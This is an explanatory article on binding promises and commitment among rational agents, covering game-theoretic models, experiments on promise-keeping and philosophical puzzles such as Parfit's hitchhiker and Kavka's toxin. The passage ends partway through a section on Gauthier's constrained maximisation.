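# Binding promises and commitment among rational agents

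## What is a binding promise, and why would rational agents want one?

A binding promise is a commitment that one agent makes to another and cannot break, or can break only by accepting a set penalty. A commitment restricts an agent's later choices, or attaches a penalty to some of them, before the agent chooses. Contracts and deposits are everyday examples. Another example, from the economics teaching site EconPort, is an arms control agreement, in which opponents sign an enforceable pledge to limit their weapons spending. The subject belongs mainly to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what several agents do, though philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have also worked on parts of it.

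A binding promise removes some of an agent's options or makes them less attractive. This can benefit a rational agent when other agents choose according to what they expect it to do. An agent acting alone generally has no reason to limit itself this way, because it can ignore any options it doesn't want. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) gives the example of a car that has to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another driver may be willing to make room, but only if the car will keep moving rather than stay in the gap. If the driver crossing the lanes could give up the option of staying there, both drivers might do better.

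### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theorists describe a situation like this as a game, which consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number representing how much the player values the outcome, all things considered. In the game below, two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Row's payoff is listed first.

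| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation. In 1950, the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about two prisoners for a seminar he gave to psychologists.

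If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row does better by defecting in both cases, so defection strictly dominates cooperation. An action *a* strictly dominates an action *a′* when *u*(*a*, *b*) > *u*(*a′*, *b*) for every *b* that the other players might do, where *u* is the player's payoff. The same holds for Column, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

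Most games have no dominant actions. The usual tool for analyzing them is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may choose their actions at random with fixed probabilities. No equilibrium can include a strictly dominated action, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

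The secured payoff is the lowest payoff that the other players can force on a player who responds as well as possible. Here it is 1, because the worst Column can do to Row is defect, and Row's best response is to defect too. No player should accept an agreement that gives them less than this.

People may not make the choice that the payoffs favor. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times, and the pair sometimes cooperated. Nash replied that this did not show defection to be irrational in a single play, since a hundred linked plays make a different game. Today's language models come closer to choosing what the payoffs favor. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that every recent model tested defected consistently in single plays of games like this one.

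### Why saying it is not enough

Suppose Row says "I will cooperate" before they play. Column's best action is to defect either way, expecting 5 if it believes Row and 1 if it doesn't. The message is cheap talk, meaning that sending it changes neither the options nor the payoffs, so Row also still does better by defecting.

The players don't misunderstand each other, either. Both know the whole game, and as Dafoe and colleagues point out, that means better information or more communication cannot repair it. Rasmusen, in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, puts it from the prisoners' side: they would like to commit themselves to silence, and lacking any way to do so they blame each other. For games with simultaneous moves there is a general version of the point, which Catonini (2019), in *Self enforcing Agreements*, treats as well known. The outcomes that players can reach by a non-binding agreement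 are the Nash equilibria. Mutual cooperation isn't one. (Unenforced promises can still matter in other games, or between players who mind breaking their word, but players who mind enough have different payoffs from the ones in the table.)

Taking turns doesn't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Hume on two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help with the harvest, but whoever receives help first has no reason to return it. The same problem arises in the running example if Row moves first. Column gets 3 from cooperating and 5 from defecting if Row has cooperated, and 0 or 1 if Row has defected, so Column defects either way. Row can work this out in advance, expects 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and defects. Even if Column promises to return any help, the promise is not credible, meaning that Column would have no reason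 to keep it when the time came.

Reasoning backwards from the last move leads to a stricter solution concept, the subgame perfect equilibrium. A strategy in a game with several moves is a plan that covers every position that could arise. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the players' plans are best replies to each other from every such position onward, including positions the players never reach. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, presents it as a refinement of Nash equilibrium that accounts for the order of moves.

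### Three ways to write a promise into a game

For a promise to alter what rational players do, then, it has to alter the game. There are three standard ways to represent that.

One kind of binding promise removes an action, so a player who promises to cooperate can no longer defect. Dafoe and colleagues call this "hard" commitment and illustrate it with an invading army that burns its boats. If both players give up defection, each gets 3. If only Row does, Column will defect to get 5 instead of 3, and Row will get 0, which is less than the 1 Row could have secured by promising nothing. So Row will want a device that binds both players or neither, such as a legal contract, which takes effect only once every party has consented.

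**A promise can carry a penalty for breaking it.** Under this "soft" commitment, a player can still defect but loses *k*, measured in the same units as the payoffs. Suppose both players have promised to cooperate, and each loses *k* for defecting, whatever the other does. Nobody receives the lost *k*.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 − *k* |
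| **Row defects** | 5 − *k*, 0 | 1 − *k*, 1 − *k* |

Against a cooperator, keeping the promise is better when 3 > 5 − *k*, that is, when *k* is above 2. Against a defector, keeping it is better when 0 > 1 − *k*, that is, when *k* is above 1. These two thresholds settle everything:

- If *k* is above 2, cooperation is dominant. Both players keep their promises and neither ever pays the penalty.
- If *k* is between 1 and 2, each player wants to do the opposite of the other: defect against a cooperator, cooperate against a defector. The game has become Chicken.
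- If *k* is below 1, defection is still dominant and the promise changes nobody's choice. It does change what they get. With *k* = 0.5 both break their word and end up with 0.5 each, half of what they would have had if they had never promised.

In the middle range, such as at *k* = 1.5, there are three equilibria. In one, Row keeps the promise and gets 0 while Column breaks it and gets 3.5. In another, the roles are swapped. In the third, both choose at random, each keeping the promise with probability *k* − 1 and expecting a payoff of 3(*k* − 1). At *k* = 1.5, that means each keeps the promise half the time and expects 1.5. This is more than the 1 they would get without promises, but if *k* is below 4/3, they expect less than 1. A penalty that is nearly large enough can therefore lead one side to honour the agreement while the other exploits it.

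**A player can make its action depend on the other player's.** Row commits to cooperate if and only if Column cooperates. Column now gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Dafoe and colleagues use this case to show that one player can solve the dilemma with a conditional commitment but not with an unconditional one.

But conditional commitments are harder to build. When both players move at once, Row cannot see Column's action, so Row needs a commitment device to check Column's choice and act on it. This device can be a contract, a delegate, a mediator, a computer program, or anything else that carries out the commitment for the agent. Also, if both players adopt the same rule, the rule no longer determines the outcome, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy their commitments.

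The condition can also refer to what others have committed to. Dafoe and colleagues cite the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which US states commit to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states commit to do the same.

### Chicken and the Stag Hunt

Chicken is the natural setting for threats. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can yield or hold firm. If both yield, each gets 3. If only one yields, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 5. If neither yields, each gets 0.

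The Stag Hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In the encyclopedia's version, each hunter gets 4 if both hunt stag, 3 for hunting hare whatever the other does, and 0 for hunting stag alone. The comparison of the three games below counts "yield" and "hunt stag" as the cooperative actions.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
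|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 each | 3 each | 4 each |
| Only one cooperates | 0 to that player, 5 to the other | 2 to that player, 5 to the other | 0 to that player, 3 to the other |
| Neither cooperates | 1 each | 0 each | 3 each |
| Secured payoff | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Equilibria without randomising | neither cooperates | exactly one cooperates | both cooperate, or neither does |

In the Stag Hunt, a hunter who is certain that the partner will hunt stag has no reason to hunt hare, but one who doubts it may. A hunter who thinks the partner equally likely to hunt stag or hare expects a payoff of 2 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, and so sensibly hunts hare. A promise only has to provide reassurance, and a penalty of a little over 1 for hunting hare would be enough to make that hunter choose stag.

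How a penalty is written can turn one of these games into another. In the table with *k*, a player is penalized for defecting even when the other player defects too. If the agreement instead excuses anyone whose partner also broke it, both players still get 1 when both defect, and a *k* above 2 no longer makes cooperation dominant. Cooperating is then the best response to a cooperator, but defecting is the best response to a defector, as in a Stag Hunt. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium, even though the excuse clause seems fair.

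Chicken shows why subgame perfection matters. Suppose one driver moves first, and the second announces beforehand, "I will hold firm whatever you do." If the first driver believes this, yielding is the best reply (2 rather than 0), and the two plans form a Nash equilibrium that gives the second driver 5. But if the first driver holds firm anyway, the second gets 0 by carrying out the threat and 2 by yielding, and so yields. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, the first driver holds firm and gets 5. The announcement would have worked if the second driver had been unable to yield, a possibility that the economist Thomas Schelling made famous.

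### Promises, threats and intentions

A promise commits its maker to something the other agent wants, and a threat commits its maker to something the other agent wants to avoid. Many commitments contain both. For example, "I will cooperate if and only if you do" combines a promise to cooperate with a cooperator and a threat to defect against a defector. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only the promise needs enforcing. Row would defect against a defector anyway, but by cooperating with a cooperator, Row gets 3 instead of 5. In Chicken, the matching commitment is to yield if and only if the other driver yields, and both parts need enforcing. A driver who yields to a yielding driver gets 3 instead of 5, and one who holds firm against a driver who also holds firm gets 0 instead of 2.

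Threats and conditional promises also differ in that the maker of a successful promise has to carry it out, whereas the maker of a successful threat does not. At the Nobel seminar recorded in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), John Harsanyi recalled the result that a threat strengthens its maker's bargaining position only if carrying it out would increase the opponent's losses from conflict by a larger proportion than the maker's own. For example, threatening to double the other side's losses while tripling one's own weakens one's position.

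Promises and threats differ from intentions. An agent can intend to cooperate, and even have a complete strategy for doing so, without being committed to anybody. The course notes *Extensive form games (and sequential games)* compare a strategy to explicit instructions left with someone who will play on the agent's behalf, and warn that this is not yet a commitment, because the agent can still change the instructions.

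Levesque (1990) gives an example of what an intention lacks. One driver, A, intends to lead another, B, home. On the way, A realises that A doesn't know where B lives. The intention can no longer succeed, so a rational A drops it, and nothing in the intention itself stops A from speeding off and leaving a puzzled B behind. An intention depends on its owner's private beliefs. A commitment to B would give B some standing, so A could not dissolve it just by changing its mind on the road.

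### Where the binding comes from

Game theory has included binding agreements from early on, but its name for games that allow them causes confusion. Nash called a game cooperative when the players can communicate and form coalitions that an umpire will enforce. In a non-cooperative game, each player acts independently. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, likewise assumed that two people could discuss their situation and agree on an enforceable joint plan. Harsanyi's summary at the Nobel seminar added irrevocable threats to what cooperative games allow. The labels describe whether players can make binding commitments, not how nicely they behave. Cooperation can occur in a non-cooperative game, as when two hunters trust each other. The Prisoner's Dilemma becomes easy when it is played as a cooperative game, because the players agree on 3 each and the umpire enforces the agreement.

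Nash proposed analysing a cooperative game by building a larger non-cooperative game in which the steps of the negotiation are moves. According to Harsanyi, as recorded by Kuhn and colleagues, Nash's papers at first encouraged theorists to develop cooperative and non-cooperative game theory almost as separate disciplines, and the shift towards non-cooperative models of cooperative games came in about the 1970s. Nash's approach makes the assumptions about enforcement visible, but it still depends on them. If "sign the agreement" is a move in the larger game, the rules must specify what happens to a player who signs and then defects, and a modeller who writes "the player pays *k*" is assuming that somebody can collect it.

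## When does a promise that nobody enforces change behaviour?

Most promises have no outside enforcer. When two people agree to meet for dinner, or two firms each say they will limit output, nobody is there to collect a penalty *k* from whoever breaks the promise. Such a promise can still change behaviour if the players' interests already favour keeping it, if they expect to meet again, if other people are watching, or if they dislike breaking their word.

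### When should a listener believe cheap talk?

Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk*, against two popular views, that messages can convey information even when sending them does not directly affect anyone's payoff, and that letting players talk will not always bring them to an efficient equilibrium. A lie can still hurt the speaker, because the speaker's payoff depends on how the listener responds.

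In one of their examples, Susan and Roberto want to eat together and have three equally good restaurants to choose from, plus a worse diner. Each gets 3 if they meet at a good restaurant and 0 if they go to different ones. Susan tells Roberto that she is going to Eatery 2. Farrell and Rabin give Roberto two tests for deciding whether to believe her:

- A message is self-committing if the speaker, expecting the listener to believe it, has reason to do what she announced. This is the same as requiring that the announced action and the listener's best reply to it form a Nash equilibrium of the game without talk.
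- A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true, and only then.

Susan's message passes both tests. If she thinks Roberto will go to Eatery 2, she wants to go there too, and if she were planning to go to Eatery 3, she wouldn't want him at Eatery 2.

Even so, there is an equilibrium in which Roberto ignores everything Susan says. If he does, she may as well talk at random, and if she talks at random, he is right to ignore her. Every game with cheap talk has a "babbling" equilibrium of this kind, though Farrell and Rabin think it absurd when the players share a language and have no reason to lie.

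In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row's promise "I will cooperate" is not self-committing, because Row would still do better by defecting. It is also not self-signalling, because Row wants Column to cooperate whatever Row intends to do.

The Stag Hunt is harder. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because stag is the best reply to stag. But the game theorist Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that this may not be enough, using a version with these payoffs:

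| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Suppose Artemis plans to hunt rabbits. She gets 8 if Calliope hunts stag and 7 if Calliope competes for the rabbits, so she wants Calliope to believe "I will hunt stag" even when it is false. Aumann concluded that Calliope therefore learns nothing from hearing it. If *p* is the probability that Artemis hunts stag, Calliope should join her only when 9*p* ≥ 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is at least 7/8.

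Farrell and Rabin accept that this objection has force but suspect that talk would still help considerably in bringing the two hunters to the stag. There is some reason to agree with them. If Artemis were confident of being believed, she would hunt stag herself, for 9 rather than 8. Lying makes sense only if she thinks there is more than one chance in eight that Calliope will hunt rabbits anyway. The objection also depends on the payoffs. In the Stag Hunt of the previous section, a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the partner does, so a hunter who plans to go after hare gains nothing by luring the partner to the stag and has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth.

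Threats in Chicken have a similar problem. "I will hold firm" is self-committing, since holding firm is the best reply to a driver who yields. But a driver who secretly means to yield would make the same announcement, since that driver also gets 3 instead of 2 if the other yields.

Conflicting preferences can keep talk from producing coordination even when each message is credible by itself. Suppose two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. Each gets 2 at their favourite event, 1 at the other's, and 0 if they go separately. "I'm going to the opera" passes both tests, and so does "I'm going to the fight". But if each person announces their own favourite at the same time, they still haven't coordinated. More talk can limit the loss. Farrell and Rabin report Rabin's result that, with enough rounds of talk, each player expects at least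 what they would get in the other's favourite equilibrium, in every plausible equilibrium.

### Playing again

Repetition can make cooperation self-committing in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose that after each round, Row and Column play another with probability δ. They promise each other to cooperate until one of them defects, and to defect forever after that.

A player who keeps the promise gets 3 in every round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). A player who breaks it gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, for 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise is at least as good when

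3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. Defecting gains 2 today and loses 2 in every later round, so it brings no net gain once the players expect at least one more round on average. These future losses deter defection as the penalty *k* does, but without anyone having to enforce them.

Punishments milder than permanent defection require a higher δ. If the players return to cooperating after one round of mutual defection, a cheater gains 2 now and loses 2δ in the next round. Because δ is less than 1, the loss is always too small to deter cheating. With two rounds of punishment, the condition is δ + δ² ≥ 1, so δ must be at least about 0.62. If both players know which round is the last, no punishment works, because they will defect in that round whatever happened before. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before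 it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Repetition doesn't remove the other equilibrium, in which both players always defect. To see what a promise can add, take δ = 3/4 and let each player choose between keeping the deal and defecting throughout. The expected totals are:

| | Column keeps the deal | Column always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row keeps the deal** | 12, 12 | 3, 8 |
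| **Row always defects** | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

This is a Stag Hunt of Aumann's kind. A Row who means to defect gets 8 if Column trusts the deal and 4 if not, so Row would propose the deal whether or not Row meant to keep it. Farrell and Rabin make this point about two firms that compete repeatedly, one of which says "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." They add that the invitation would become self-signalling if punishment left a cheat sufficiently worse off than if there had never been a deal. That could happen between firms, but not in the running game, where mutual defection already holds each player down to the secured payoff of 1 and no punishment can go lower.

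So Row's words cannot prove Row's good faith, but Column may not need much proof. Column does better by keeping the deal whenever the probability that Row will keep it is at least (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1). At δ = 1/2, Column has to be certain. At δ = 3/4, a probability of one in five is enough, and at δ = 0.9, about one in seventeen. A long future makes the promise worth keeping and also lowers the confidence Column needs, since misplaced trust leads to one bad round and justified trust brings many good ones. This may be why competition authorities dislike firms talking to each other about prices, even though the talk is not binding. Farrell and Rabin note that the experimental evidence generally supports the authorities.

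### Partners who change

If Row meets a different Column every time, no Column can punish Row later, but other people can if they know what Row did. *Words are not Wind* (Krellner and Han, 2025) presents an evolutionary model of this in which players make joint commitments in public. A joint commitment is a pair of promises that take effect only if both parties make them, as with marriage vows.

The Prisoner's Dilemma here differs slightly from the running example. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by *b*, so a player always gets exactly 1 more by defecting. Before playing, each player can offer to commit. If both do, they have an "arrangement", and each pays a fee *c*ₐ. Then the two play while everyone else watches. The observers think well of a player who cooperates within an arrangement and badly of one who defects within it. They don't judge play outside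 an arrangement.

A strategy combines a rule for committing (never, always, or only with partners of good reputation) with a rule for cooperating (never, always, or only within an arrangement), which makes nine strategies. With *b* = 5.5 and a fee of 1, two players who trust each other and keep their word get 3.5 each. If a faker enters an arrangement and defects, the faker gets 4.5 and the victim gets −2. Without an arrangement, careful players defect and get 0.

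A faker does better than an honest player the first time. After that, only onlookers who misread what happened (1% of them in the standard setting) still think well of the faker, and careful players refuse further arrangements with the faker. This exclusion is the punishment, and the players who impose it lose nothing by doing so.

Krellner and Han simulated 100 players, all starting as defectors who never commit. At each of 100,000 steps, one player either compared payoffs with another and perhaps copied that player's strategy or, 1% of the time, switched to a random strategy. Cooperation took over wherever the value of mutual cooperation, *b* − 1, was greater than the fee, *c*ₐ. In almost all of that range, players cooperated more than 70% of the time, and the rate was close to 90% when onlookers made no mistakes.

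The most common strategy was to commit only with partners of good reputation and cooperate only within arrangements, but it never took over the population permanently. Onlookers sometimes misread an action, which leads these careful players to turn away some honest partners and earn slightly less than trusting players, who commit with everybody. The trusting players spread, fakers then exploit them, and careful players drive out the fakers. Because of this cycle, there is less cooperation when its benefit is very large compared with the fee, since turning away an honest partner then forfeits more and trusting players spread faster.

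It matters that onlookers judge only what happens inside an arrangement, because in older models of reputation, a player who defects against a known cheat may lose standing with anyone who still thinks well of the cheat. Here, a player who distrusts someone can decline to commit without losing standing. It probably also matters that the commitment is joint. Krellner and Han did not simulate a case where onlookers judge one-sided promises, but they argue that a player could then escape judgement forever by never promising, so partners would have no reason to promise either.

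In the model, everyone sees every interaction, and nobody is ever wrong about whether an arrangement existed. The authors expect less cooperation if either assumption fails, but they don't know how much less. The players also copy successful behaviour rather than reason about what to do, so the simulations show which habits would spread in such a population, not what a newcomer who reasons about the choice should do there.

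### A conscience as the penalty

Some people keep promises to strangers they will never see again, even when nobody is watching. A model can represent this by lowering a player's payoff when they break their word. Heller and Sturrock (2020) do this in *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs*, where two partners in a joint project first promise each other a level of effort between 0 and 1 and then choose how much to exert.

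If a player exerts effort *x* and the partner exerts *y*, the player's material payoff is *xy* − *cx*²/2, where *c* is the cost of effort and lies between 1 and 2. Breaking a promise to exert effort *s* subtracts a further λ(*s* − *x*)²/2, so doubling the shortfall quadruples the loss. The parameter λ measures how much the player minds breaking a promise.

Without the psychological cost, a player's best effort is *y*/*c*, a little less than the partner's. Each undercuts the other, and the only equilibrium is no effort at all, though both would be better off working. With the psychological cost, the best effort becomes

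*x* = (*y* + λ*s*)/(*c* + λ),

which is a compromise between undercutting the partner and keeping the promise. One would expect cooperation to improve as λ rises. It does, up to a point, and then it collapses. The table gives the equilibrium for two players with the same λ when *c* = 1.2. If both could somehow be made to exert full effort, each would get 0.40.

| λ | Promise | Effort | Material payoff to each |
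|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| 2.4 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reason lies in the first stage, when the players decide what to promise. A bigger promise from one player makes the other work harder, because it is a credible sign of more effort to come and the two efforts reinforce each other. Per unit of promise, the partner's effort rises by λ/((*c* + λ)² − 1). Against that, a bigger promise is more painful to fall short of. When both have promised the same amount, promising more is worthwhile only if

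λ > (*c* − 1)((*c* + λ)² − 1).

At *c* = 1.2, this holds for λ between about 0.18 and 2.42. Below that range, players care too little about their promises to change their behaviour. Above it, each player is so attached to their own promise that they barely respond to anyone else's. Choosing a promise is then almost the same as choosing an effort level, so players undercut each other's promises just as they would have undercut each other's effort. If the effort cost *c* exceeds 1.25, no shared value of λ satisfies the condition.

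Here, the players choose what to promise, whereas the content of the promise was given in the case with the fixed penalty *k*. If promises bind them too tightly, they promise nothing.

Another kind of equilibrium is possible when the players differ in how much they mind breaking promises. If one minds a great deal, the other minds little, and *c* is below √2, the more scrupulous player promises full effort and the other promises less but gets the higher payoff.

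Heller and Sturrock also ask which values of λ would survive if people with higher material payoffs became more common. When effort reduces a player's payoff by little enough for promises to work, a population in which everyone has the highest λ that still supports full promises (2.42 in the example) is stable. More scrupulous people end up in partnerships where nobody works, while less scrupulous people get less effort from their partners. But this requires each player to see exactly how scrupulous the other is before they make their promises, which would be hard for strangers.

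### What people do

Most later work starts from an experiment in *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006). Two students, A and B, play a game once. If A chooses Out, each gets $5. If A chooses In, B can choose Don't Roll, which gives B $14 and A nothing, or Roll, which gives B $10 and lets a die decide whether A gets $12 (with probability 5/6) or nothing. An A who gets nothing can't tell whether B chose Don't Roll or the die roll was unlucky. A selfish B takes the $14, so an A who expects this chooses Out.

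In one version, B could first send A a handwritten message saying anything except who B was. These messages raised the share of Bs who chose Roll from 44% to 67% and the share of As who went in from 56% to 74%. When Charness and Dufwenberg raised the payment for staying out to $7 each, messages raised the share of Bs who rolled from 25% to 49% and the share of As who went in from 23% to 47%. Messages from A to B had no such effect on rolling.

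Promises seemed to be what mattered. Across both versions, 79% of the Bs who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who could have promised but didn't. In the $7 version, the figures were 83% and 16%. An A who went in there gave up a sure $7 and could expect about $8.30 if B had promised or $1.60 if B hadn't, so going in was worthwhile only when B had promised. In this game, an unenforceable promise was good evidence of what B would do.

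Charness and Dufwenberg explain the effect of promises by guilt. Let τ be B's estimate of the probability A assigns to B rolling. B then believes that A expects $10τ from going in. If B doesn't roll, A gets nothing and B feels guilt of 10γτ, where γ is B's sensitivity to guilt. B therefore rolls if 14 − 10γτ < 10, or γτ > 0.4. A promise works by raising τ, because B believes A now expects more and so would feel guiltier about not rolling. The same reasoning applies to the running Prisoner's Dilemma example. If Row knows that Column is cooperating and hoping for 3, Row gains 2 by defecting but feels guilt of 3γτ, and so cooperates if γτ > 2/3.

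The students' guesses fitted this account. Charness and Dufwenberg paid the Bs to guess how likely the As thought the Bs were to roll. In the $5 version with messages from B, Bs who rolled guessed 73% on average, and those who didn't guessed 45%. But the causation could run the other way, because a B who simply likes keeping promises will roll and may also suppose that A expected it.

Vanberg (2008) found a way to separate the two in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* He had 192 students in Jena chat in pairs by computer. The students knew that one of each pair would later be picked at random to choose between Roll and Don't Roll, for the same amounts in euros. Most promised each other that they would roll. Vanberg then gave half of the choosers a new partner and let them read what someone else had told that partner. The partners never learned of the switch. So a chooser might face someone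 who had received a promise and expected as much as the original partner did, but to whom the chooser had promised nothing.

Choosers who had made a promise rolled 73% of the time for the person they had made it to, but 54% of the time when switched to a partner who held someone else's promise. Their guesses about the partner's expectations hardly differed between the two cases, so guilt at disappointing expectations alone doesn't explain the difference. Vanberg concluded that people have a preference for keeping their own word.

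That result no longer looked decisive after *Promises and Partner-Switch* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa, 2021) tested the same switch in the original game, where only B sends a message and only B's promise is at stake. In that experiment, 226 students in Rome each played ten rounds. The table compares how often players who had made a promise chose Roll in the two experiments.

| The partner had received | Vanberg | Di Bartolomeo and colleagues |
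|---|---|---|
| this player's own promise | 73% | 74% |
| someone else's promise | 54% | 70% |
| no promise | 52% | 59% |

Behaviour depended on who had made the promise in Jena, and on whether the partner had received one in Rome. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that a difference between the two games explains this. Vanberg's students exchanged promises without knowing who would have to keep them, which is close to making an agreement, and people may feel bound by an agreement in a way they don't by a one-sided promise. An earlier study by the same three with Francesco Passarelli fits this suggestion, since it used a game close to Vanberg's and supported his conclusion. They acknowledge that a difference between students in Thuringia and students in Rome could also explain the conflicting results. In Rome, the Bs who had made no promise themselves were no more likely to roll for a partner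 who had received one (31%) than for a partner who hadn't (39%), so the evidence for guilt comes only from people who were already inclined to make promises.

Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) used an unreliable random device to change what partners expected without changing the promise, and found that people kept their promises more often when the partner expected more. They suggest that a person cares about another's expectations only after creating them with a promise. That would explain why Vanberg's students ignored the hopes that strangers had raised, but not why the Romans honoured them.

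People may act on both motives at once. In *Promises, Expectations, and Social Cooperation*, Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer (2019) asked people to imagine telling a seller that they would buy a product, then finding it cheaper elsewhere. Some read that they had promised to buy, and others that they had only mentioned a plan and had said outright that it was not a promise. Each also read that the seller was certain they would buy, thought the chance was fifty-fifty, or was certain they wouldn't. They then estimated how likely they were to buy from the first seller.

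People were more inclined to buy if they had promised to, even when the seller was certain they wouldn't. They were also more inclined to buy when the seller's expectations were higher, even without a promise, and expectations had a stronger effect when there had been one. This study separates the motives most cleanly, because the experimenters could set the promise and the expectation independently. It is also the least like real life, because participants could say they would buy without losing any money. Saying "this is not a promise" may not only withhold a promise but also warn the seller not to count on the sale.

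Later experiments have reproduced the basic effect of messages. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a repeat of the original experiment under a double-blind procedure, meant to rule out that students were behaving well for the experimenter's benefit. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones. Vanberg also found the effect. When he let pairs chat and didn't switch partners, 74% rolled, compared with 51% of those who couldn't communicate.

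It is less clear whether the promise itself produces the effect. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) replaced the free-form message with a ready-made promise that B could send or not. People then behaved much as they had when no messages were possible. In *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?*, Ismayilov and Potters (2016) let people communicate but not make promises, and average cooperation didn't fall. They concluded that promises don't make people trustworthy, and that cooperators are more likely to send them. Vanberg's results fit this conclusion poorly, since the same kind of promiser behaved differently depending on who had received the promise. But even if Ismayilov and Potters are right, A has good reason to pay attention to a freely written promise, because it helps A predict whether B will roll.

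## Is it rational to keep a promise when breaking it pays?

Hume's two farmers both lose their corn because neither can trust the other to return a day's help. In *Of the obligation of promises*, Hume thought that people had solved this problem without becoming any kinder. They invented a form of words, the promise, and whoever uses it accepts "the penalty of never being trusted again in case of failure". A promise gives speakers a new motive to keep their word, since they want other people to go on making deals with them, whereas announcing a resolution only reports motives they already have.

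Game theorists wrote down this same argument from repetition and reputation two centuries later, and their version has the same gap. *The Mental States First Theory of Promising* gives the example of a traveller who passes through a remote town, cons people out of their cash, promises to pay it back and disappears. If word never gets out, the traveller never suffers Hume's penalty and seems to have no self-interested reason to pay.

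### The hitchhiker and the toxin

The gap can also hurt the promiser. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines someone whose car breaks down at midnight in a desert. They have no money with them, so they promise the only other driver around, a stranger, a large reward if the driver takes them home. But they cannot lie convincingly, and they never do anything they believe will be worse for them. They know they won't pay, because paying will be worse for them once they are home. The driver can tell, and they spend the night in the desert.

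Parfit says the hitchhiker cannot simply decide to keep the promise, even though so much depends on it. People cannot decide to do what they know they will not do, and this hitchhiker knows that they will break the promise when they reach the front door.

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, isolates that last point with a case that has no driver. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and the money will be in your account by ten tomorrow morning. You keep it whether or not you then drink the toxin.

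Most people would put up with a day's illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. You can foresee this at midnight, so you expect not to drink it, and if you expect to change your mind about drinking, you don't intend to drink. The billionaire's terms rule out commitment devices that could solve this problem, such as hypnotists, hired killers, or a contract that gives your fortune to a political party you dislike if you don't drink.

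Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly under voluntary control, because they are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, much as beliefs rest on evidence. A reward for intending to drink the toxin is not a reason to drink it. Wapner (2024) considers an imperfect lie detector. Lie detectors today are right perhaps 70 to 80% of the time, so someone who falsely claimed the intention would succeed in 20 to 30% of cases and win $200,000 to $300,000 on average. This changes the expected payoff from lying, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to form the intention sincerely.

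The hitchhiker needs the same kind of intention. Three claims are each plausible here, and they cannot all be true:

- A rational agent always chooses the act with the best consequences for itself from that moment on.
- The driver can tell what the hitchhiker will do, and nobody will punish a broken promise.
- A rational hitchhiker can get home by promising to pay.

Hume denies that the promise-breaker goes unpunished. If the hitchhiker has a conscience that makes breaking the promise painful, paying is the better option after all. The philosophers below mostly leave the story as it is, so they have to either give up the claim about rational choice or accept that the hitchhiker won't get a lift.

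### Constrained maximisation

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier rejects the claim about rational choice and compares two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser keeps an agreement only when keeping it has the higher expected payoff. A constrained maximiser is willing to keep mutually beneficial agreements with people who are likely to keep them too. Mintoff spells this out for the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (1993): a constrained maximiser cooperates when the expected payoff of cooperating is higher than the payoff of mutual defection.

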